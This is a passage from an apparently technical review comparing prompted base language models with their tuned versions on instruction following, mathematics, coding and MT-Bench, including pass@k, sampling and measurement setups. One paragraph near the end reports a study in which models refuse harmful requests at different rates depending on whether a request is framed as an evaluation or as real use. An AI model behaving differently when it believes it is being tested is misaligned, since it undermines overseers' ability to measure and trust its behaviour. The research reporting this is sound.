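Tuned models also have habits from training that can conflict with instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether they can set aside those habits when an instruction requires it. The chat models probably do better on IFEval, even though they have a usual style of their own, because they have learned from many varied examples that an explicit instruction takes priority over it.

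None of the three example questions in URIAL's prompt sets a constraint, so the base model never sees an answer that changes style to meet one. A prompt could include such examples, like an answer written without commas at the user's request. Huang and colleagues didn't try this, and they note that they didn't explore demonstrations with other types of question. Two-turn demonstrations improved follow-up answers, so demonstrations with constraints might improve IFEval scores too. But a few examples can't cover IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction, and a model that copies the examples too closely might drop the commas from every answer.

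Demonstrations are easier to use when every answer needs the same format. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) recommends them for testing base models on mathematics, because base models follow complex instructions poorly. Instead of telling the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, as the usual prompt does, the *BOSE* prompt shows it several solved problems that end with a boxed answer. On IFEval, the required format changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to understand the description of the format.

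Prompted base models' weakness at following instructions seems to depend on the kind of instruction. With the prompt that reached 25.9% on IFEval, the 70B base model easily beat the chat model on the instruction-following part of T-Eval, a small test of tool use.

### Extraction questions on MT-Bench

MT-Bench's ten extraction questions also test format to some extent, since they ask the model to pull information out of a text, often in a set form. GPT-4's grades therefore reflect both content and format. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' average extraction scores over both turns for URIAL-prompted base models and their official tuned versions.

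| Model | Prompted | Tuned | Tuned lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.40 | 6.33 | 2.93 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.70 | 7.40 | −0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.25 | 9.16 | 3.91 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.20 | 9.75 | 3.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.95 | 8.78 | 2.83 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.75 | 6.75 | −1.00 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 7.45 | 8.50 | 1.05 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 9.20 | 9.10 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 8.20 | 9.38 | 1.18 |

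The prompted Llama 3 and 3.1 models did far worse than their tuned versions. Llama-3-70B scored 6.20 with the prompt and 9.75 when tuned, and its prompted score was below that of the older Llama-2-70B. Prompted models scored higher in three pairs. Each average covers only 20 answers, so gaps of a few tenths mean little.

The tuned models' average lead over prompted base models was 1.56 points on extraction, compared with 1.44 across all eight categories and 1.77 on writing, so these results don't show that extraction is a special weakness of prompted base models. GPT-4-Base did better on extraction than on any other category, which suggests that the text to extract from, and perhaps a clearly specified task, kept its answers on topic. If prompted base models were bad at every kind of formatting, they should have done especially badly on extraction.

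Extraction questions may be easier for prompted base models than IFEval prompts because the format usually suits the task. Lists of names and tables of figures are natural ways to present extracted information, and base models have seen many of them in pretraining. But few texts answer a question about an ice rink without using a comma. GPT-4 may also overlook a small formatting mistake that IFEval's program would catch.

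### Newer base models

IFEval scores for newer base models with a URIAL-style prompt are hard to find. Research on better prompts has mostly used tests graded by a language model. Liu and colleagues, for instance, tested their method on AlpacaEval 2.0 and just-eval-instruct, which reward the style that the demonstrations teach. Luan and colleagues write that detailed evaluations of base models are uncommon in general. Their own evaluations cover mathematics, logical reasoning and multiple-choice questions.

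*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies instruction following in recent models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, and uses prompts as one way to adapt them. But its aim is to measure how little information the adaptation takes.

Tests for tuned models have become harder. IFBench, released in 2025, has 58 types of constraint, more than twice as many as IFEval (*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, 2026). Huang and colleagues' results for Llama 2 therefore remain the main direct evidence on how well prompted base models obey checkable constraints. Newer base models could do better, since their pretraining data may include many assistant answers written to a user's specifications. They could also fall further behind their tuned versions, which have improved too. On MT-Bench, the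 gap between prompted and tuned models was wider for Llama 3 than for Llama 2 at both sizes.

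## Why do prompted base models trail in mathematics and coding?

Lin and colleagues wrote that, even with URIAL, a model may need tuning for coding, mathematics and interactive agents, which are programs that work through a task step by step using software tools. For each, they cited a project that had fine-tuned a model for the purpose, such as WizardCoder for code.

In the MT-Bench scores that Zhao and colleagues published, Llama-3-70B averaged 3.80 out of 10 in mathematics with URIAL and 7.35 after tuning. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that base models can often solve such problems but write a correct solution in only a small share of attempts, and that training raises this share. The tuned models probably also learned from extra mathematics and code. The URIAL prompt contains almost no worked solutions, but how much that matters is less clear.

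### Scores by subject

The table gives average scores over both turns, each from 20 graded answers. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Model | Coding, prompted | Coding, tuned | Mathematics, prompted | Mathematics, tuned | Humanities, prompted | Humanities, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.65 | 2.95 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 8.08 | 9.58 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.15 | 3.75 | 3.60 | 4.10 | 9.75 | 9.85 |
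| Llama-3-8B | 4.15 | 5.95 | 2.60 | 5.05 | 8.90 | 9.90 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.35 | 7.85 | 3.80 | 7.35 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.35 | 6.40 | 3.25 | 6.50 | 9.00 | 9.80 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 4.60 | 4.35 | 3.40 | 3.95 | 9.08 | 9.45 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 3.80 | 5.45 | 3.35 | 3.40 | 8.95 | 9.90 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5.25 | 7.10 | 5.85 | 7.03 | 9.80 | 9.65 |
| GPT-4 | 5.55 | 8.55 | 5.98 | 6.80 | 5.93 | 9.95 |
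| Average | 4.21 | 5.82 | 3.71 | 5.18 | 8.61 | 9.79 |

The tuned models led by 1.46 points in mathematics and 1.61 in coding, close to their average lead of 1.44 across all eight subjects, so on average mathematics is not a special weakness of prompted models. The two subjects stand out mainly because their scores are so low.

However, the gap varies widely between model families. In mathematics, the three Llama 3 and 3.1 models trailed their tuned versions by 3.08 points on average, and the other six models by only 0.65. The tuned Llama 2 and Mistral-7B models scored poorly in mathematics themselves, between 2.40 and 4.10, so their prompted counterparts had little room to trail them.

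In two pairs, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the prompted base model scored slightly higher on coding than the tuned model. This may be chance. A lead of 0.40 averaged over 20 answers is eight points in total, and a single answer scoring 9 instead of 1 could account for it.

GPT-4-Base had the highest mathematics score of any prompted model and trailed the GPT-4 assistant by only 0.82, compared with 4.02 in the humanities. It scored about the same in both subjects, while every other prompted model did far better in the humanities. A mathematics problem may keep a base model on task, as extraction questions seem to, because the text after a problem is usually its solution. The mathematics gap is also small because the GPT-4 assistant scored only 6.80, less than the tuned Llama-3-70B.

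These scores also include the weakness on follow-up questions. Zhao and colleagues report scores by subject and by turn, but not by subject within each turn. The tuned Llama-3-70B led by 3.55 points in mathematics and by 2.34 across all subjects, so roughly two thirds of its mathematics lead reflects its general lead across subjects. Mistakes carried over from the first answer could also lower follow-up scores more in mathematics than in other subjects.

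### How little the prompt shows about solving problems

The original URIAL prompt contains no mathematics or code. The version that Zhao and colleagues print adds one easy word problem but no code. In the problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer opens with a greeting and a proposal to think step by step, then reaches 48 + 24 = 72 in three numbered steps.

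The prompt therefore shows that an answer should set out its steps, but not how to deal with a hard problem. Lin and colleagues' longer prompt, with eight demonstrations, includes one on mathematics and one on coding. On Mistral-7B, the overall grade barely changed (4.62, against 4.63 with three demonstrations), and the average answer shortened from 186 words to 161. These figures cover all subjects, so they could hide an improvement in mathematics alone.

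Good demonstrations can make a large difference in mathematics. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, describes tests that varied the length of the worked solutions in prompts for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Longer solutions generally raised scores, although models responded differently.

The same developers found that demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems, so they removed the demonstrations from those tests and let each model choose the length of its answer. They did not test a chat prompt, but if it has the same effect, Natalia's three short steps could make a base model stop too early on a difficult problem.

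### Solving one kind of problem and answering every request

A base model's score on a test like MATH500 is a poor guide to how well it will do as an assistant. The tester knows in advance that every question is a competition problem, so the prompt can contain solved problems of the same kind, all with the answer in the same format. A program checks only the final answer, and anything the model writes after it usually doesn't lower the score. Researchers call the result few-shot accuracy. Luan and colleagues' prompt, for example, contains solved problems with boxed answers.

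In-context alignment is harder because one prompt has to serve every request and the whole answer is judged, not only the final result. Solved equations in the prompt might help with MT-Bench's mathematics questions, but they could also make a blog post read like a proof.

Good few-shot accuracy shows that a base model has a skill, but not that it will use the skill when a user asks an ordinary question. Retrieving examples for each question, as Han did, could make this more likely, since the prompt for a mathematics question would then include worked mathematics problems. But Han tested creative and open-ended requests, so his results don't show whether this works for mathematics.

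### Correct solutions that a model rarely writes

A base model may be able to solve a problem and still fail on nearly every attempt. Suppose it writes a correct solution in one attempt out of a hundred. A user who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong answer, but 256 independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 92% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

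Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. In the kind of training they studied, the model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts whose final answer is right, without showing the model solutions from any other source.

To estimate pass@k, they drew n attempts at each problem and counted the correct ones, c. The chance that at least one of k attempts picked from those n is correct is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They averaged this chance over all the problems in a test. They gave the base models no demonstrations, so that examples in the prompt would not affect the comparison.

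In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, was trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, then tested on 821 similar problems and on MATH500. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Version | Similar problems, 1 attempt | Similar problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
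| After 450 training steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

With 256 attempts, the base model solved nearly all of MATH500. Training more than doubled its score with a single attempt but hardly changed its score with 256 attempts. Since the training supplied no worked solutions, most of the 40-point gain on single attempts must have come from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already write.

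Yue and colleagues also conclude that base models overtake the trained ones when both get enough attempts, but their results support this less firmly. On MATH500 with 256 attempts, models trained with six different reinforcement learning methods scored between 96.4% and 97.4%, all slightly higher than the base model. The trained model in the table fell below the base model on both tests only after longer training. Base models had a clear lead on some other tests. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

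They also found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, at least once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all among those 23. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, cite two other groups that found base models ahead of trained ones when given many attempts.

A correct final answer does not prove that the solution was sound. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at each problem, enough for random guessing to hit the right number 64% of the time. They removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could sometimes answer them correctly without any reasoning. They then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had reached the right answer on seven of these, and at least one solution was valid for five of the six that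 they could judge.

Yue and colleagues picked one solution from 2,048 attempts as an example of strong reasoning, but it is less convincing than they suggest. The problem gives the number of residents of a town who own each of four items, and the numbers who own exactly two and exactly three. It asks how many own all four. The base model's first two tries led to impossible results, which it flagged before starting again. On the third, it used a correct formula and got the right answer, 73. But it added the four ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancelled out, so the right answer was partly luck.

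Guessing is much less of a problem in coding, because a wrong program will almost never pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding, with the trained models ahead when given one attempt and behind when given many. But these results are only indirect evidence about base models. Reinforcement learning applied directly to base models is often unstable in coding, so the comparisons started from models that had already had some tuning.

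More recent base models also solve hard problems occasionally. The AliceAI developers report that two other base models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base, can do so without demonstrations. They use pass@k with many attempts because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between attempts.

### Getting better answers without training

A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who wants one answer and can't tell which of the 256 is correct. Karan and Du looked for a way to get a better single answer from a model without training it, without giving it examples and without checking its results.

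The probability a model assigns to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and answers with a high probability tend to be better reasoned. Karan and Du therefore raise each answer's probability to a power α and sample answers in proportion to the result. They use α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature, a common setting that makes a model favour its most likely next tokens, is different from Karan and Du's method. Suppose a model has three possible answers. One starts with A and has a weight of 40, and two start with B and have a weight of 25 each. With α = 2, low temperature adds up the weights for each first token and then squares the totals. This gives 1,600 for A and 2,500 for B, so it favours B. Karan and Du's method squares the weight of each complete answer and then adds up the squares for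 each first token. This gives 1,600 for A and 1,250 for B, so it favours A, the start of the most likely answer.

Calculating this exactly would mean adding up every possible answer, so they approximate it with a standard statistical procedure called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

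min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x given x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ given x)]),

where q is the probability that rewriting one version would produce the other. The program tries ten rewrites, then adds the next 192 tokens and repeats the process. In all, this takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer normally.

The table gives results for two base models. The MATH500 and HumanEval columns show the percentage of problems solved. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and automated tests check the solutions. The AlpacaEval 2.0 column shows win rates on general requests. The last row is for models that Karan and Du trained with GRPO on mathematics problems.

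| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 7.05 | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 5.29 | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 8.59 | 74.8 | 57.3 |
| GRPO training | 74.0 | 56.1 | 7.62 | 78.5 | 53.7 |

On MATH500, Karan and Du's sampling method closed 86% of the gap between ordinary sampling and GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B and 87% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Low temperature alone closed 54% and 67%, so much of the improvement needs no new algorithm. Zhao and colleagues had already run their models at temperature zero on MT-Bench, so their prompted base models probably had much of the benefit of low temperature, yet they still trailed in mathematics.

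The HumanEval comparison is less fair to GRPO, which trained the models only on mathematics. The ordinary-sampling results may also contain a mistake, because the two base models have identical scores on HumanEval and again on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, which would be a surprising coincidence. Karan and Du's largest gain in coding, from 21.3% to 73.2%, was on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a tuned model.

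Karan and Du's method made little difference on general requests. Qwen2.5-7B gained 20.8 points on MATH500 but only 1.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where low temperature lowered its score. Better sampling can evidently bring out a base model's mathematical ability without making it a good assistant. None of these tests include follow-up questions, so they don't show whether the method helps with those.

The same base model can get very different scores in mathematics. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B solved 34.5% of MATH500 on a single attempt. In Karan and Du's, it solved 49.8% with ordinary sampling and 62.8% at low temperature. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the two groups' versions solved 74.4% and 74.0%, although they had trained on different problems. Reinforcement learning seems to make a model answer more dependably, whereas a base model's score depends heavily on the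 prompt and the sampling method.

Karan and Du's method is slow, and later work has tried to improve on it. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, to guide the sampling.

### What extra mathematics and code add

Training can also teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Yue and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a weaker model trains on a stronger model's solutions. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on long solutions from the much more capable DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k, so it could solve a wider range of problems and solve them more often. Reinforcement learning on the same base model had not widened that range.

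Supervised fine-tuning also trains official instruct models on finished answers. If those answers include good solutions to mathematics and coding problems, some of a tuned model's lead may come from ability that no prompt or sampling method could have drawn out of the base model. However, the evidence comes from one small model and an unusually strong teacher.

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities the base model already has. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that it can take a model beyond its base version when the training follows a curriculum, an order of problems designed to help the model learn. When Yue and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each problem during training instead of 8, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They left open whether training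 on a larger scale would change that.

The MT-Bench scores fit the idea that tuning data made a difference. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned model gained 3.25 points in mathematics and 4.10 in coding, while the prompted base model gained only 0.20 in each. Meta putting much more mathematics and code into the tuning of Llama 3 could explain this. But the base model probably improved more than these scores show, since the prompted Llama-3-70B did badly on follow-up questions in general.

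Tuning on general instructions does not reliably improve coding. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on general instructions written by a language model lowered its score on a coding test from 26.6 to 13.4 and its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3. Whether a tuned model leads in coding therefore depends on its tuning data, and an early instruct model could easily be no better at coding than its prompted base model, as happened with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1.

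## How much of the gap comes from the way it is measured?

The way researchers measure the gap can change it from almost nothing to about one point. On the MT-Bench average for Llama-2-70B, Huang and colleagues found the tuned model 0.97 points ahead of the base model prompted with URIAL, while Zhao and colleagues found it 0.09 points ahead. Assistant-style text in the pretraining data and decoding settings chosen to suit base models both narrow the gap. Prompts written for older models and official tuning that teaches much more than format both widen it.

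### Two measurements of the same models

The table gives MT-Bench averages over both turns for the two Llama 2 sizes that both studies tested.

| Study | 7B with URIAL | 7B chat | Tuned lead, 7B | 70B with URIAL | 70B chat | Tuned lead, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 4.83 | 6.53 | 1.70 | 7.11 | 7.20 | 0.09 |
| Huang and colleagues | 3.35 | 5.71 | 2.36 | 5.34 | 6.31 | 0.97 |

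Huang and colleagues report lower scores than the other study throughout, but the difference is about twice as large for prompted models as for tuned ones. At 70B, the prompted model scored 1.77 points lower and the chat model 0.89 points lower.

The two papers document several differences in setup.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the 70B weights | No reduction reported | 4 bits per weight |
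| Decoding | Temperature 0, with a repetition penalty of 1.15 on base models only | Temperature 0, no penalty reported |
| Grader | GPT-4 | GPT-4o on just-eval-instruct, none named for MT-Bench |
| Source of the prompted score | URIAL's public repository | Their own run |
| URIAL's demonstrations | Renewable energy, arithmetic, deep-frying a turkey | Renewable energy, the torture request, deep-frying a turkey |

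Quantization, which reduces the precision of a model's weights, lets a large model run on less hardware but may lower its quality. Huang and colleagues describe their weight precision, decoding and grader only for their first experiments, on just-eval-instruct, so they may have changed some of these for MT-Bench.

Nobody appears to have rerun the comparison changing one setting at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. Quantization can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree at 7B, where Huang and colleagues report no quantization. Grading with GPT-4o doesn't necessarily lower scores much. Hua and colleagues used it and got 4.70 for Llama-2-7B with URIAL, close to Zhao and colleagues' 4.83 and far from 3.35.

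The disagreement between the two studies seems too large to be due to chance. The tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 averaged 7.64 in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison and 7.55 in a later experiment. A lead of 0.09 is about the size of that difference, but the two studies' leads at 70B differ by 0.88.

Even within one study, the tuned model's lead depends on which versions of the two models are compared. In further tests by Huang and colleagues, the 70B base model scored 5.68 with the prompt that had done best on just-eval-instruct, and the chat model scored 5.91 with its usual system prompt. The chat model's lead ranges from 0.23 to 0.97, depending on which scores are used.

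In both studies, the tuned model's lead is larger on follow-ups than on opening questions. It grew by 0.61 points at 7B and 0.66 at 70B in Zhao and colleagues' results, and by 0.42 and 1.33 in Huang and colleagues'. The base models' extra weakness on follow-ups is therefore better supported than the size of any average gap.

### Decoding settings

At temperature 0, the software always picks the model's most probable next token. At higher temperatures it picks at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called top-p can limit the choice to the more probable tokens.

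MT-Bench's default settings vary the temperature by subject and include no repetition penalty. Lin and colleagues instead ran URIAL at temperature 0 with a penalty of 1.15. According to Zhao and colleagues, Lin's team did not explicitly discuss this choice.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters with Mistral-7B-v0.2 on MT-Bench's opening questions, keeping the penalty at 1.15 and varying the temperature and top-p. With URIAL's settings, the base model scored 6.61 without demonstrations and 7.00 with URIAL. Without demonstrations, its score depended heavily on the temperature. With URIAL, it scored about the same at almost every combination except temperature 1 with no top-p limit, where the software sometimes picks very improbable tokens. The tuned model's score barely changed across the settings. Runs without the penalty, and on a Llama 3 base model, led them to the same conclusion.

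URIAL's decoding settings therefore narrow the gap, because they help the base model and make little difference to the tuned one. Zhao and colleagues used these settings for all nine of their pairs, but applied the penalty only to the base models. With MT-Bench's default settings, the prompted base models would probably have trailed the tuned ones by at least as much.

The penalty could, however, lower a base model's scores in coding and mathematics, because it discourages repeated tokens, and programs have to reuse variable names and calculations have to repeat numbers. This is a guess, since only overall scores are available for the runs without the penalty.

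The decoding settings also affect how much of the improvement should be credited to the prompt. On opening questions, the unprompted Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 and the tuned version scored 8.06, and URIAL closed only about a quarter of that gap. Over both turns, URIAL raised the base model's average by 0.17 points. In Huang and colleagues' results, it raised Llama-2-70B's average by 1.88 points, from 3.46 without the prompt. Decoding may not be the only reason for the difference, since the models also differ, but the apparent value of a prompt clearly depends on how well the base model does without one.

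The unprompted model also looks better on MT-Bench, where it scored 6.61, than on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it won only 2.9% of its comparisons. Adding the URIAL prompt raised its MT-Bench score by 6% but nearly tripled its win rate, to 8.2%. A passable answer can get 6 or 7 out of 10 and still lose almost every direct comparison with a strong assistant's answer.

### How well one prompt suits different models

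Three of Zhao and colleagues' nine pairs involve models from Lin and colleagues' original study. The tuned models led by an average of 0.66 points on these three pairs and 1.83 on the other six. The three include both of the near-ties among the nine pairs, but also Llama-2-7B, which trailed its tuned version by 1.70 points.

A prompt that suits one base model may suit another less well. The three Evol-Instruct examples that Zhao and colleagues found by searching on Mistral-7B-v0.2 raised that model's first-turn score by 0.69 points, but had mixed effects on Mixtral-8x22B and a version of Llama-2-7B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, they raised the Llama model's win rate from 1.8% to 2.9% and left Mixtral's almost unchanged, at 14.7% against 14.8%.

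Hua and colleagues got similarly uneven results with their restyled demonstrations. The table compares URIAL with their best MT-Bench prompt, which has three factual examples.

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Restyled, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Restyled, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.49 | 6.01 | 3.91 | 3.84 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.26 | 5.44 | 6.22 |
| OLMo-7B | 4.54 | 5.13 | 2.49 | 2.56 |

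The restyled prompt helped Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B (an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI) on opening questions but hardly changed their follow-up scores. For Mistral-7B-v0.1, it slightly lowered the opening score and raised the follow-up score by 0.78 points. Testing the prompt on only one of these models could therefore give a misleading picture of how much it helps with follow-ups.

Safety behaviour also transfers unevenly between base models. On just-eval-instruct, the URIAL prompt reliably produced refusals in Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-7B, which scored 4.89 and 4.42 for safety, but often failed to do so in OLMo-7B, which scored 2.70.

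Prompts don't always transfer between tests. For each size of Llama 2, Huang and colleagues chose the prompt that scored best on just-eval-instruct. On MT-Bench, those prompts did slightly worse than standard URIAL at 7B (3.13 against 3.35) and 13B (3.59 against 3.74). They did better only at 70B.

Using URIAL as the standard prompt probably makes the gap look small on the models it was written for and larger on newer ones. A prompt tuned for each new model would probably narrow the gap.

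Hua and colleagues report that Mistral-7B-v0.1 with their prompts beat its official instruct model on all three of their benchmarks. They take this as evidence that prompting can bring out the ability of a sufficiently capable base model. However, that instruct model is the early one that URIAL had already nearly matched, so we can learn little from this result about stronger tuned models.

### What official tuning includes

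Developers train their assistants directly on the skills that prompted base models lack, as well as on the format of interaction. The gap between a prompted base model and its official instruct model therefore reflects more than how well a prompt can teach that format.

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes this training for Qwen2, a family of open models from Alibaba. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning on single-turn and multi-turn instructions. Preference training followed, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

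The data came from several sources:

- For mathematics, a model wrote many solutions to each problem. The developers kept the ones that reached the right answer and that the model judged reasonable, and paired correct with incorrect solutions for preference training.
- For coding, a model wrote programs along with test cases, and the developers ran the programs to see which passed.
- For instructions with constraints such as a length limit, a model wrote a short Python function to check whether an answer complied.
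- For literary writing, the developers took good works in the public domain and had a model write instructions that could have produced them.

They also had Qwen models make existing instructions harder by adding constraints, and had people rank several answers to the same request.

The first three kinds of data correspond closely to the gaps on mathematics, coding and IFEval, and the multi-turn instructions to the gap on follow-ups. The constraint data is close to practice for IFEval. An official model's lead can therefore owe a good deal to deliberate training in the tested skills. Qwen2 is not one of the nine pairs that Zhao and colleagues compared, so its data doesn't show what those models learned.

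This widens the gap, and the effect grows as tuning improves. Between Mistral's v0.1 and v0.2 releases, the tuned model's lead in average MT-Bench score grew from 0.18 to 1.37 points.

Using official models can also understate what tuning can achieve. Zhao and colleagues chose them for simplicity and note that some versions tuned by outsiders score higher.

A prompted base model can outscore a tuned model when the tuning is weaker. At 70B, Huang and colleagues' prompted base model had a higher MT-Bench average than the versions they had fine-tuned on Alpaca and LIMA, though not at 7B or 13B. The 70B base model still trailed the official tuned model by a full point. To save computing resources, they had trained only a small set of added weights and limited the Alpaca examples to 512 tokens, which may have held the fine-tuned versions back.

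### Instruction data in base models

Some base models are trained on more than ordinary web text. Yang and colleagues report that they added high-quality instruction data covering many tasks to Qwen2's pretraining to improve in-context learning and instruction following. They also used earlier Qwen models to filter out poor data and write new pretraining text. The Qwen2 base model has therefore already had some of the training that in-context alignment is supposed to replace.

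According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the developers of the next version used Qwen2's instruct models to score pretraining data for quality. They also used two 72-billion-parameter tuned models, one specialised in mathematics, to write synthetic data, particularly on mathematics, code and general knowledge.

Yue and colleagues and Karan and Du both found evidence, using Qwen2.5-7B, that base models can already solve hard mathematics problems. The model's ability came from pretraining, but the pretraining data included text written by tuned models, and tuned models helped select it. The results therefore don't show that a model can learn to write correct solutions from human text alone.

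*Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, argues that the line between base and instruct models is fuzzy because developers often mix instruction datasets into pretraining, deliberately or not.

Instruction data in pretraining should raise a base model's score and narrow the gap, probably most on single questions in a familiar chat format, since those are easiest to learn from such data. The gap is still wide for the Llama 3 models, whose pretraining data may also have included assistant-written text. If such text helps, the gap would be even wider for a base model trained without it.

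### Newer open models

Comparisons on base models from 2025 and 2026 support the idea that the size of the gap depends on the setup, but none repeats the MT-Bench comparison with URIAL.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports the most recent comparison, between the 7B Olmo 3 base model and its instruct version. The researchers gave both models the same harmful requests, with the same decoding settings, and presented each request in three ways: as part of an internal safety evaluation, as real use, and with no such context. The instruct model refused more often than the base model in all three, by 33.6 percentage points in the evaluation version, 18.6 in the real-use version and 21.8 in the neutral one. Changing a few words of context from real use to evaluation therefore nearly doubled the measured effect of tuning.

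The same study shows how hard it is to score base and instruct models by one rule. The base model's responses averaged 433 tokens and the instruct model's 31. An automatic rule for spotting refusals was uninformative on the base model's output, so the researchers had to use a judge to classify all 840 of its responses. The study was a small pilot on one pair of models and used no demonstrations.

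Prompt format may also change how large the gap looks without changing which model is ahead. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5 models ordered pairs of items as a reference did, and by how wide a margin. The main experiments gave base and instruct models the same plain prompt, and a second run used the chat format that comes with the models. The instruct models did better in both runs at every size, but the margins for the 3B and 7B instruct models were much larger in the chat format. These are single estimates with no measure of uncertainty.

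Base models score higher on some tests. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six open base models with their chat versions on specialist knowledge, such as general economics, and found that the base models generally did better. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 lost the most from tuning, while Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B lost less and occasionally improved. Llama-3.1-8B is one of the models whose tuned version led by nearly two points on MT-Bench, so the same tuning can look very valuable on one test and slightly harmful on another.

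Luan and colleagues tried to make tests fairer to base models. Besides using their prompt of solved problems, they turned each multiple-choice question into a fill-in-the-blank sentence and scored each option by the probability the model assigned to it. They report that their method makes results for base models agree better with those for instruct models, as measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of two rankings. Better agreement means that the best base model is more likely to become the best instruct model, but it doesn't mean that the gap between the two is smaller.

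Ponce and Etchegoyhen's 2025 comparison on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and EuroLLM is the closest thing to a replication with URIAL, but it used only single-turn questions. A multi-turn version is feasible because Olmo 3 and several other recent model families include a public base model.

Developers rarely release the base versions of their most capable closed models, so the comparison is usually impossible for those models. Zhao and colleagues could test GPT-4-Base only because OpenAI gave them access through a programme for researchers. GPT-4-Base and its tuned counterpart have the largest second-turn gap of the nine pairs, and most other researchers cannot check whether a different prompt or different decoding settings would shrink it.

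## Does a skill that needs training have to be absent before training?

No, a base model may already have a skill but show it rarely, or only with exactly the right prompt. Training can then make the skill dependable without adding it. Yue and colleagues' sampling results suggest that this often happens in mathematics. We therefore can't tell from a gap between a prompted base model and its tuned version whether tuning taught something new. Researchers disagree about how much tuning usually teaches, partly because they define having a skill differently.

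### What the superficial alignment hypothesis claims

*LIMA*, which tuned a model on 1,000 examples, introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", meaning the kind of text that suits an assistant.

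If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. The *LIMA* examples reflect this idea, with answers in one style and questions on many subjects.

*LIMA* doesn't define knowledge, capability or format precisely, so some cases are hard to classify. For example, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has the capability in one sense but not in another.

### Scores that keep rising with more data

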